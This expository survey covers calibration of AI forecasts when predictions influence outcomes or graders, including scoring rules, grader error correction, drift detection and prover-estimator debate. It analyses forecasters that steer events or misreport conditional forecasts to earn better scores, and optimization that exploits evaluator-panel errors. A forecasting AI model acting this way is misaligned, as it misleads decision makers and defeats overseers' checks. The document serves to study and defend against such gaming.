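There may also be no correct forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives an example in which officials impose social distancing if the forecast probability of many Covid-19 cases is above 1/2. Distancing always prevents a large number of cases, which always occurs without it. A forecast above 1/2 therefore makes the true probability 0, and any other forecast makes it 1, so no forecast matches the probability it produces. The 1954 theorem does not apply because the officials' response is discontinuous at 1/2.

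A forecaster who always says 0.9 prevents every outbreak but has an ECE of 0.9, while one who alternates between 0.4999 and 0.5001 has almost no smooth calibration error but prevents only half of the outbreaks. A continuous response would make a correct forecast possible again, but it would not solve this problem. If a forecast of $p$ led to an outbreak with probability $1-p$, the correct forecast would be 0.5, and half of the outbreaks would still happen.

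Many useful forecasts are made to help prevent the events they predict. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) mentions doctors who predict a medical condition so that they can prevent it, and Kehrenberg and colleagues describe school districts that predict which students may not graduate in order to help them. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) argues that when we ask an AI system to identify future risks, we want its predictions to be self-defeating. A system could then get a poor calibration score because people acted on its warnings and prevented the events it predicted.

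### Calibrated predictions despite feedback

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, supplied the algorithm missing from the 1954 argument. He asks for predictions that pass a chosen collection of tests $\mathcal{C}$. Each test c gives a weight between −1 and 1 to a case, depending on its features x and the forecast p, and the weighted errors must nearly cancel:

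$$\bigl|\mathbb{E}\,[\,c(x,p)\,(y-p)\,]\bigr|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every } c \text{ in } \mathcal{C}.$$

For yes-or-no events, this is equivalent to *outcome indistinguishability*, which means that no test in a given collection can distinguish the real outcomes from simulated ones. Each simulated outcome is the toss of a coin whose chance of heads is the forecast. The real outcomes are those that occur after people have reacted to the forecasts.

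Perdomo's main example uses the defensive forecasting method of Vovk and colleagues, but replaces the evaluator's stake with a weighted sum of past errors. Past cases get more weight if their features and forecasts resemble those of the new case. The algorithm picks a forecast that makes the sum zero, or an extreme forecast of 0 or 1 if none does. The new error then cannot reinforce the old ones, whichever way the event turns out, so the method works even if someone chooses the outcome after seeing the forecast.

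After n rounds, the algorithm has used n prediction rules. The final predictor picks one of them at random for each new case. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its error on every test is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{|\mathcal{C}|}{n}}+4\sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal{C}|+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $|\mathcal{C}|$ is the number of tests. For 100 tests and a 5% chance of failure, the bound is about 0.21 after 10,000 cases and 0.02 after a million.

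The theorem does not require outcomes to respond smoothly to forecasts, so it covers schools that help every student whose forecast is below a cutoff. It assumes that outcomes are bounded, that new cases keep coming from the same population, and that each outcome depends only on the features and forecast of that case. The last assumption would fail if a forecast for one bank frightened another bank's customers. The defensive forecasting algorithm also requires tests that vary continuously with the forecast. A test that checks only forecasts of exactly 0.7 is not continuous, so the result does not contradict the lower bound of 1/2 on ECE.

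Guarantees stronger than calibration can still be impossible to achieve. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) studies prediction sets, which are lists of possible answers meant to contain the right one with a stated probability. At the equilibrium that repeated retraining reaches, a method can guarantee this probability with nontrivial sets only if L, a measure of how strongly the population responds, is below 1. The data needed grows by a factor of about $1/(1-L)^2$, which is 25 at L = 0.8. The limit on L does not apply to calibrated probabilities because they don't have to rule out any answer.

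### Calibration ignores steering

Perdomo warns that forecasts that meet his own guarantee can be very poor. In his example, an event has probability $p+0.01$ after a forecast $p$ of at most 0.5 and $p-0.01$ after a higher one. A forecaster who picks at random between 0.5 and a number just above it passes every continuous test almost perfectly. Its expected squared error is about 0.25, as high as that of the worst forecaster who always gives the same value. Always forecasting 0 would lower the event's probability to 0.01 and the error to 0.01. The ECE is 0.01 for both forecasters, so it does not distinguish them either.

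Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe two ways to lower a predictor's error. *Learning* fits the predictions to the world as it is, while *steering* changes the world to make it easier to predict. Calibration does not reward steering. Perdomo concludes that a good predictor in a social setting should steer, and that the choice of penalty should reflect the outcomes people want.

That choice matters because an ordinary accuracy score rewards forecasts that make the event more predictable, whatever their effect on people. In the drift example, the honest forecast of 0.3 has an expected Brier score of 0.21. The mistaken forecast of 0.9 scores better, at 0.186, because it makes the event more predictable. The best-scoring forecast is 0, which reduces the event's probability to 0.06 and so scores 0.06. In the smoother bank-run example, the best-scoring forecast is 1, which produces a run 94.6% of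 the time.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point when responses are drawn from a smooth random distribution. For the Brier score, a little calculus explains why. The expected penalty is $p^2-2p\,f(p)+f(p)$, and setting its derivative to zero gives

$$p-f(p)=f'(p)\left(p-\tfrac12\right).$$

The error is zero only if the forecast is 1/2 or a small change in the forecast would not affect the event's probability. If α is 0.2 in the drift example, the best-scoring forecast is about 0.233, and the event then has a probability of about 0.287. In simulations with five possible outcomes and randomly generated linear responses, the distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities averaged 0.10.

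### Scoring rules adjusted for influence

For yes-or-no events, a different proper scoring rule can make this error as small as desired if the evaluator knows a bound on how steeply the event's probability changes with the forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues use rules whose stakes rise exponentially with the forecast, so a forecaster loses more score by misreporting than it gains by influencing the event.

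The penalties soon become too uneven to be practical. If the slope can be as high as 0.5 and the evaluator wants an error of at most 0.01, the rule must penalize a small misreport about 360 times as heavily near 2/3 as near 1/2. A model trained under such a rule might learn to forecast well near 2/3 and badly near 1/2. Every rule that meets the error limit has a similar imbalance. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for all responses whose slope is within a given limit.

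These rules also make the forecaster favour either the highest or the lowest fixed point, so it may still choose the one with the bank run. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest training methods, such as repeated retraining, that treat the current outcomes as fixed while improving the forecast. These methods lead to fixed points under suitable conditions and give the forecaster no reason to prefer one, although the starting point may still determine which one it reaches.

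Chan proposes paying human experts a fixed fee and penalizing them if an audit finds that they misreported. This removes the reward for steering the outcome, but the auditor needs an independent estimate of the right probability. Chan also concedes that it is unclear how to penalize an algorithm this way.

### Scoring forecasts that nobody saw

Another approach is to score a forecaster only when its forecast could not have influenced anyone. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rorke, 2017) proposes hiding the answer from everyone on a few randomly chosen occasions, while an automated process waits for the outcome and rewards the forecaster for accuracy. The reward is zero when the answer is shown, so the forecaster does best by predicting what would happen if nobody read its answer.

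This gives a forecast of 0.3 in the drift example. In the Covid example it gives 1, because case numbers are always high when officials receive no warning. Officials who see that forecast can act on it, and the forecaster is not penalized if they prevent the outbreak.

Hiding a warning may allow an outbreak, and it also reduces the data available for scoring. If the system hides 5% of 1,000 forecasts, only 50 count towards the score, and for events with a rate of 0.3 the standard error of the observed rate is about 0.065. The hidden cases must also be representative, which they will not be if people can guess the forecast or treat silence as a sign of danger.

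Some forecasting tests keep a language model's answers secret until the outcomes are known. A model that does well on these tests may not stay calibrated once many people act on its answers. Even a forecast that only one person sees can change an event under that person's control, such as whether they finish a project on time.

### Forecasts conditional on the response

Boeken and colleagues recommend asking for a separate forecast for each possible response. In the Covid example, the forecaster would give a probability of 1 that there will be many cases if people don't distance, and 0 if they do. Both forecasts are correct, and they remain correct after they are published. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) similarly projects temperatures under different air pollution scenarios.

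This works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the response. If a warning also frightens people into staying at home without an official order, the forecaster must condition on that too. Boeken and colleagues prove that when we know only which variables can affect which, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist if and only if the variables it conditions on block every path from the forecast to the outcome.

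Scoring conditional forecasts brings back the incentive to misreport, because only the forecast for the chosen action can be scored. In an example that Boeken and colleagues adapt from earlier work, one action succeeds with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.25, and a decision maker picks whichever has the higher forecast. An honest forecaster has an expected Brier score of 0.25. If the forecaster instead reports 0.2 for the better action and 0.25 for the worse one, the decision maker picks the worse action and the expected score improves to 0.1875. The forecaster's record is also perfectly calibrated, because the false forecast is never tested.

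Boeken and colleagues show that this is a general problem for ordinary scoring rules, and propose two fixes. One is to score the forecaster on how well the decision turns out, with a small bonus for accuracy. The bonus must be small enough that a worse action never gives the forecaster a higher score, so the evaluator must know the smallest difference in expected benefit between any two actions.

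The other repair removes the event's unpredictability from the score. If a forecast of p applies to n events that followed the same action, and a share $\bar y$ of them occurred, the penalty is

$$(\bar y-p)^2-\frac{\bar y(1-\bar y)}{n-1}.$$

The second term corrects for chance. For a forecast of 0.7 and 60 occurrences in 100 events, it lowers the penalty from 0.01 to about 0.0076. Forecasters no longer gain by making events easier to predict, but the dishonest forecaster in the example still scores as well as the honest one, because both are right about the action taken. The method needs several outcomes for each forecast and action, so it cannot score a forecast of a single election.

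A decision maker can test forecasts about actions it would otherwise never take by occasionally choosing at random and giving rarely chosen actions more weight in the score, but this sometimes leads to bad decisions. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, avoids this problem by having two or more forecasters compete. With two forecasters, each receives its own accuracy score minus the other's. An easily predicted event raises both accuracy scores equally, so neither forecaster gains by steering the decision towards it. Hudson proves that the decision maker can then obtain honest conditional forecasts and always take the best action, and that only zero-sum competition makes this possible. In a toy environment, models trained this way did not learn to steer the decision, even when the environment rewarded it. Zero-sum training also removed steering from a model that had already learned it,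 faster and more fully than ending the reward did.

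## When the grader depends on the model's outputs

A forecast can change how an event is recorded without changing the event itself. Suppose a language model claims that two drugs are safe to take together and gives the claim a probability of 0.9. The model's output doesn't change how the drugs act, but a grader's decision about whether the claim is true may depend on how the model worded it, how confident the model sounded, or what mistakes the model and the grader share.

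The problem is small for questions about elections and prices, because public records settle most of them. It is larger for answers in the model's own words, such as explanations, code reviews and research findings. Another language model often grades such answers, as in the tests of probes by Sarfati and colleagues. So far we have assumed that the grader makes no mistakes.

### Splitting the measured error

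Let $y_t$ be 1 if claim t is true and 0 otherwise, and let $z_t$ be 1 if the grader records it as true. Write $\bar y_p$ and $\bar z_p$ for the averages over all claims with forecast p. Then

$$\bar z_p-p=(\bar y_p-p)+(\bar z_p-\bar y_p).$$

The left side is the measured gap, which is all the evaluator sees. It equals the true gap plus the grader's net error at that forecast value.

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.9 to each of 100 claims, of which 60 are true. The grader accepts all 60 true claims and 30 of the 40 false ones, so it records 90 claims as true. The grader overstates the share of true claims by 0.3, which cancels the model's overconfidence, so the measured calibration error is 0 when the real one is 0.3.

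Grading errors can also make a calibrated model seem overconfident. If a grader gets a random 10% of labels wrong, events that the model forecasts at 0.9 will have a recorded frequency of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

The theorems about calibration still hold, but for the grader's labels instead of the facts. For example, suppose tickets are sold at 0.8, and each pays 1 if a claim is true. A user who trusts the forecasts buys all 100 and loses 20. Refusing them would have avoided the loss, so the user's swap regret is 20. If we compute it from the grader's labels, the same user appears to gain 10 and have no regret.

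E-values have the same limitation. If an evaluator bets at 0.6 against the forecasts of 0.9 and settles the bets by the facts, the e-value reaches 20 after about ten claims at the average growth rate. If the evaluator settles the same bets by the grader's labels, the e-value tends to shrink, because the forecasts are calibrated to those labels.

A truthful measure rewards a model for honestly forecasting the grader's label, even when that label differs from the truth. Suppose the model knows that 60% of a set of claims are true and that the grader will accept 90% of them. Its expected Brier score is 0.09 if it says 0.9 for each claim and 0.18 if it says 0.6, so it gets a lower penalty for overstating the probability that the claims are true.

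Training on the labels therefore calibrates the model to the grader. If the grader accepts every true claim and 75% of false ones, a claim that is true with probability q has a probability of 0.75 + 0.25q of being accepted. The best-scoring forecast for a claim that is certain to be false (q = 0) is then 0.75. A model trained this way would never give a probability below 0.75, yet it would appear perfectly calibrated in a test that used the same grader.

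### Errors that the model and the grader share

A grader without an answer key has to compare answers with its own, so it accepts a wrong answer whenever it would make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes, across more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

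Suppose a model answers 40 questions wrong, and the grader would also get 30 of them wrong. If the two choose the same wrong answer on 60% of those 30, the grader marks 18 wrong answers as right. If each instead picked at random among three wrong options, the grader would mark only about 10 as right.

Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. A better grader from another developer may therefore still share errors with the model it grades.

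Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the key for grading others. Each grader overstated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself and understated that of more accurate ones, because it rejected right answers to questions it had got wrong. A grader less able than the model can therefore make a calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.95 to each of 100 answers, of which 95 are right, but the grader knows the right answer to only 80 of the questions. The grader can accept at most 80 right answers and 5 wrong ones, which gives a measured accuracy of at most 0.85, so the perfectly calibrated model looks overconfident by at least 0.10.

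Evaluators often use a panel of graders in the hope that their mistakes will cancel. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families. They judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. If k graders' errors have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, the panel is worth about as much as

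$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent graders. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine were worth about 2.2. At that correlation, no panel of any size could be worth more than 2.6.

The panel was right on 72.0% of the items, and its best single member on 71.8%. Kohli estimates that nine independent graders with the same individual error patterns would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, which would be expected on fewer than one item if their errors were independent. Better methods of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap. People often disagreed about these items too, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings. But Kohli found nearly the same effective number, 2.0, on a different task in which the graders chose the better of two answers.

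### Graders inclined to agree

The grader in the example, who accepts 75% of false claims, is realistic. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models write feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students and then grade one another's feedback. Human experts checked the feedback from six of the models. Most graders accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Their overall accuracy looked high because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid.

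Gemini 2.5 Pro caught more of the invalid feedback than any other grader, at 53.5%, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback. The graders all worked on a single task and date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may do better.

A majority vote of the 14 graders caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback. A rule that rejected feedback whenever at least four graders objected caught 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback.

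An evaluator who knows how often a grader errs can correct for it. If the grader accepts a share a of true claims and a share b of false ones, then $\bar z=a\bar y+b(1-\bar y)$, so

$$\bar y=\frac{\bar z-b}{a-b}.$$

In the example, this gives (0.9 − 0.75)/(1 − 0.75) = 0.6, the true share. Jain and colleagues estimated the acceptance rates from a small set of human labels. With labels for five models, they could predict another model's share of valid feedback to within 1.2 percentage points.

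The correction is sensitive to small errors in b when the grader accepts most answers. If b is 0.80 rather than 0.75, the estimate in the example falls from 0.6 to 0.5. Jain and colleagues also assume that a grader's acceptance rates are the same for every model. To correct a calibration test, an evaluator would also have to assume that the rates are the same at every forecast value, and they are not if confident claims are more persuasive.

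### Confidence, selection and optimization

A grader who sees the stated confidence may use it to settle doubtful cases. Suppose the grader can check a random share c of the claims and accepts each of the others with the probability the model gave it. The recorded frequency is then $c\,\bar y_p+(1-c)\,p$, and the measured gap is

$$\bar z_p-p=c\,(\bar y_p-p).$$

If the grader can check half the claims in the example, the recorded frequency is 0.75 and the measured gap is 0.15 instead of 0.3. A partly self-fulfilling forecast shrinks the gap in the same way, but it changes the actual outcomes, while the grader's deference changes only the recorded ones. An evaluator can measure how much a grader defers to the model by showing it the same claims with different stated confidences.

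The model may also influence which claims the grader checks. Suppose it words 50 of the 100 claims precisely and the other 50 vaguely, and that 45 of the precise claims and 15 of the vague ones are true. A grader who skips the vague claims will record a frequency of 0.9 and find no error. Dawid's theorem allows an evaluator to select claims by the forecast and the past record, but not by anything that reveals the outcome. Vague wording reveals it if the model is vaguer about claims that are likely to be false.

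Missing grades can distort results even when they are missing by accident. In the test by Jain and colleagues, 9.7% of the grades were missing, mostly because graders did not follow the required format. A majority vote misjudged one model's share of valid feedback by 14.8 points. After the researchers recovered most of the missing grades, the largest error was 4.8 points.

Optimization can find a grader's mistakes without any intention to deceive. Suppose a program generates K answers and keeps the one with the highest average score from a panel of graders. The winner is likely to be an answer that the panel overrates. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), Afrin and Shihab prove a bound on the average amount by which its score overstates its quality. If the error in the panel's score has standard deviation s and extreme errors are no more common than under a normal distribution,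 the overstatement is at most

$$s\sqrt{2\ln K},$$

plus any constant bias in the panel's scores. This is about 2.4s for 16 answers and 3.3s for 256.

Adding graders lowers s only to the extent that their errors differ. With the average correlation of 0.391 that Kohli measured, the standard deviation of a nine-grader panel's error is 68% of a single grader's, and no panel, however large, could get below 63%. The bound also applies to a search that learns from earlier scores, but only if the errors are still as small conditional on everything the search has learned. Long training against the same grader may well violate this condition.

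Afrin and Shihab also prove that nobody can detect an error shared by all the graders from their scores alone. If every answer were slightly worse than assumed and every grader slightly more generous, the scores would not change. Agreement among the graders does not rule out such an error, because a shared error makes them agree. To detect it, the evaluator needs information from outside the panel.

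### Fixed rules, blind grading and audits

The simplest precaution is to fix the resolution rule before the model answers. The rule specifies which source will settle the question, on what date, and what happens if the source is unclear. For the claim about two drugs, it might specify a particular reference work. This makes the grader less likely to be persuaded by the model's answer, although a grader can still misread the source.

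The rule should also keep unresolved claims in the record. In the example with 50 vague claims, the evaluator knows only that 45 of the other 50 are true. The share of true claims among all 100 therefore lies between 0.45 and 0.95, a much weaker result than the 0.9 from the precise claims alone.

Blind grading hides the stated confidence from the grader, and preferably the model's name too. This keeps the grader from deferring to the forecast, but the grader may still share the model's errors or tend to agree with claims in general. For example, the grader who accepted 75% of false claims never looked at the forecasts, yet the resulting grades still hid an error of 0.3.

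Random audits deal with every channel at once, provided that the auditor can establish the truth. After the model has made its claims, the evaluator draws some of them at random and has them checked by a more reliable method. If the evaluator audits 20 of the 100 claims in the example, the standard error of the true share is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6\times0.4}{20}}\approx0.11.$$

On average, 12 of the 20 will be true. The gap of 0.3 is almost three standard errors, so even this small audit would probably detect it. Detecting smaller gaps takes much larger audits. If 85% of the claims given 0.9 were true, the evaluator would have to audit about 200 of them for the gap of 0.05 to equal two standard errors, and would need a separate sample for each forecast value.

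The grader's labels can make an audit slightly more efficient. The evaluator can use the 20 claims to estimate how much the grader overstates the true share, then subtract this from the recorded 0.9. The grader is wrong about 30% of the claims, always in the same direction, so the standard error of this estimate is $\sqrt{0.3\times0.7/20}$, or about 0.10, compared with 0.11 from using the true labels alone. Kohli cites a 2025 proof by Dorner and colleagues that if the grader is no more capable than the model, no method of correction can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half.

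The time an audit takes depends on the claims. In the study by Jain and colleagues, the experts took about 200 hours to check roughly 5,000 pieces of feedback from five models, or two to three minutes each. Checking a research finding could take weeks.

Auditors also make mistakes, and Afrin and Shihab show that random noise in their reference scores looks exactly like an error shared by all the graders. An evaluator can remove this effect by using two references whose errors are independent, such as a human expert and an automatic check.

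### Telling a changed grader from a changed model

An audit measures the grader's error at one time, but the grader may change later. A company that grades its product with another firm's model may receive a new version of that model without notice. If the scores then fall, either the product has become worse or the grader has become stricter.

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, proposes a way to tell whether the product or the grader has changed. Before monitoring starts, the evaluator sets aside fixed, human-scored examples called anchors. At regular intervals, the current grader rescores a randomly chosen anchor. One betting test checks for a fall in the product's scores, and a second checks for any change in the average difference between the grader's scores and the human scores on the anchors.

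Under Li's rule, the evaluator attributes the change to the grader if the anchor test raises an alarm first, or within a set number of steps after the main test. If only the main test raises an alarm in that time, the evaluator attributes the change to the product. A change in the product cannot affect the anchors, because their examples and human scores are fixed. The probability of attributing a product change to the grader therefore stays below a chosen level, however often the evaluator checks.

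Li tested the method on two real changes to the grader. When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro, the method detected a change in the grader in all 60 runs and never attributed the change to the product. When Li gave the grader a stricter prompt, the method attributed the change to the grader in 110 of 120 runs. It did so in all 240 runs on a second dataset, where the prompt changed the scores more. A standard significance test, repeated after every new score, gave false alarms in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed.

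A stricter grader lowers the product's scores as well as the anchors', so the main test may raise a false alarm before the grader has scored enough anchors to reveal the cause. Li therefore recommends scoring anchors often enough that the anchor test is likely to detect the change in the grader first.

Anchors reveal a change in the grader but not an error present from the start, because the test compares the grader's scores with its own earlier ones. They also would not reveal that a model had learned to exploit an unchanged grader. The model's scores would rise while the anchors' scores stayed the same, and Li's main test checks only for falling scores.

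### A weaker model as a reference

A second model known to be well calibrated can also provide outside information. Kong, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration without Ground Truth*, use a weaker but better-calibrated model to correct a stronger one without labels. They note that a language model is often better calibrated before the final stages of training than after, so the earlier version can serve as the reference.

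In their example, the strong model assigns a 10% chance of doubling in value to half of a set of investments and a 70% chance to the other half. The weak model assigns 50% to all of them. The strong model's forecasts imply that 40% of the investments will double, so the two models cannot both be calibrated. If the weak model is calibrated, the strong model's two forecasts must average 50%. The smallest change that achieves this, measured by squared distance, is to raise them to 20% and 80%.

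This change lowers the expected Brier score by 0.01, whatever the true rates in the two groups, as long as they average 50%. More generally, Kong and colleagues prove that the improvement is at least the distance the forecasts move, measured in the way that matches the scoring rule. In their experiments on open language models, the method reduced the Brier score and the expected calibration error, with results close to those of methods that use labels.

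The guarantee depends on how well calibrated the reference is. If 40% of the investments double, the strong model was right on average, and the same change makes its expected Brier score worse by 0.01. Kong and colleagues show how the guarantee weakens as the reference becomes less calibrated, but an evaluator still has to know how calibrated it is. They can measure this on questions with known answers, but have to assume it for claims nobody can check. A reference trained on the same data as the strong model may also share its errors.

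### Prover-estimator debate

Audits are impossible if nobody can establish whether a claim is true, for example because it concerns a program too large for anyone to read. One proposal is *debate*, in which a second AI system attacks the claim and the two systems break it into smaller claims until they disagree about something a person can judge.

The older form of debate has a weakness called the *obfuscated arguments problem*, which the researcher Beth Barnes described in 2020. Suppose a debater falsely claims that a very large number is prime. It divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. A quick test tells both debaters that the number is not prime, so one of the ten claims must be false. But it may be practically impossible to tell which one, because that requires finding a factor. The honest opponent has to choose a range to challenge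 and will usually choose a wrong one.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the opponent's task. The opponent, called the *estimator*, only has to state probabilities, and the *prover*, who makes the original claim, has to find fault with them. The debate starts with the prover answering a yes-or-no question and the estimator giving a probability for the answer "yes". Each round then goes as follows:

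1. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right, and divides the claim into q subclaims.
2. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
3. The protocol draws one combination at random from these probabilities and works out whether the current claim would then be true. The prover gains or loses the difference between this result and the estimator's earlier probability, depending on whether it named the right direction.
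4. The prover chooses one subclaim as the next current claim.

After d rounds, the remaining claim is simple enough for a person to judge, and this judgment settles the last bet. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. Each payment has the same form as a bet in a sequential calibration test, with the prover as the evaluator who bets against the forecasts.

In the example with the large number, the estimator can predict that exactly one of the ten claims is false, with each equally likely to be the false one. This gives each claim a probability of 0.9 and the original claim a probability of 0, so the estimator is consistent. The prover cannot identify the false claim either. Whichever claim it chooses is true nine times out of ten, so its bets gain nothing on average, and the estimator wins without finding the factor.

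### What the debate guarantees

The guarantee has two parts, and both depend on how sensitive a claim is to errors in its subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a division into subclaims *ρ-stable* if the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim's truth value is wrong with probability at most ε. Suppose the claim is that most published trials of a drug show that it works, and two thirds of them do. A quarter of those positive trials would have to be wrong to reverse the conclusion, so ρ is 4. If a claim needs all ten of its subclaims to be true, one error is enough to reverse it, so ρ is 10.

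The first part of the guarantee protects an honest prover. If the prover can answer every subclaim correctly and its divisions are ρ-stable, its expected payoff is at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ against any estimator. Take ρ = 2 and three rounds. At the start, the prover receives 1/16 if a random draw from the estimator's first probability matches the prover's answer. An estimator that gives the right answer a probability of 0 avoids losing this 1/16. To remain consistent, it must then be wrong by at least 1/2 about some subclaim, 1/4 in the next round and 1/8 in the last. Because the stakes double each round, the estimator loses at least 1/8 whenever it returns to accurate probabilities or a person exposes the error.

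The second part limits what a dishonest prover can gain. For every prover there is an estimator that keeps the prover's expected payoff to at most

$$\frac{\text{share of questions answered correctly}}{\rho^{d+1}}+\eta,$$

where η is as small as desired. This holds even if the prover's divisions are unstable or its subclaims are impossible to check. Wrong answers therefore reduce the prover's payoff. Suppose the prover does as well as it can, given that the estimator will respond in the best way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that it then answers more than 95% of questions correctly, if the honest prover's conditions hold for nearly all questions. With ρ = 2 and three rounds, each condition may fail for at most one question in 1,600.

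The estimator only has to produce probabilities that the prover cannot distinguish from the truth on average over the questions, even if they are wrong about individual subclaims. This requirement is a version of the outcome indistinguishability that Perdomo obtained for social predictions. The proof starts with equal probabilities for all combinations of subclaims and adjusts these estimates whenever some test built from the prover can distinguish them from the truth. The test's result determines the direction of each adjustment. A standard result on gradient descent limits the number of adjustments, so the final estimator is a fairly small program that calls the prover.

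Nobody could carry out this construction in practice, because each adjustment requires the true answers. The estimator it produces is also expensive. For questions of length n, its size is of order

$$\frac{q\,2^{3q}\,n\,d^2}{\eta^2}.$$

With three subclaims per round, three rounds, ρ = 2 and the 95% guarantee, the formula gives about 35 billion times the length of the question, ignoring a constant. The factor $2^{3q}$ is there because the estimator needs a probability for every combination of subclaims. The formula is an upper bound, and a trained model might need much less. The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda *Computational Complexity Theory* lists reducing this requirement as an open problem.

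### Objections and a first experiment

The stability requirement rules out some honest arguments. One wrong step in a mathematical proof can invalidate the conclusion, so dividing a proof into ten necessary steps gives ρ = 10, and the honest prover's guaranteed payoff after three rounds is only 1/10,000. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using proof-checking software for such claims and debate for conclusions that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence.

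The first version of the paper defined stability using conditional probabilities, and its main theorem contained an error. A July 2026 revision corrected the error by using the separate probability of each subclaim instead. Barnes had already objected to the first version in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's (2025) summary, *Prover-Estimator Debate*. She argued that debaters may know an answer without having a short and stable argument for it, so the result gives little indication of how often obfuscated arguments will be a problem in practice. Her objection also applies to the revised theorem, because a prover with only unstable arguments may lose even when it is right.

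In the same discussion, Irving explained that the prover and estimator must have similar knowledge. A much stronger prover could steer the debate towards flaws that the estimator cannot see. He also conceded that systematic errors by the human judges could break the scheme. The theorem defines a true claim as one that follows from the judges' answers to the simplest questions. If the judges accept 75% of false answers to those questions, the estimator does best by predicting what they will accept, just as a model trained on an agreeable grader's labels does best by predicting what the grader will accept.

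The first attempt to train models this way did not succeed. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) used Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters as prover and estimator on multiple-choice questions about long texts, and used larger language models in place of the human judge. They trained the estimator to minimize its Brier score and rewarded the prover for exposing the estimator's errors. The estimator's Brier score fluctuated and did not steadily improve. The prover hardly changed, and its rewards stayed near or below zero. It often produced subclaims that had little to do with the original claim, and in a published transcript the estimator answered close to 0.5 every time.

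Guan and Hou say their results do not refute the theory, but they attribute the failure to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way models learn, not merely to model size. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. None of the models was large, the debates were short, and the judges' labels were noisy. Guan and Hou also did not test deliberately obfuscated arguments, so it is still unknown whether a trained estimator can withstand them.
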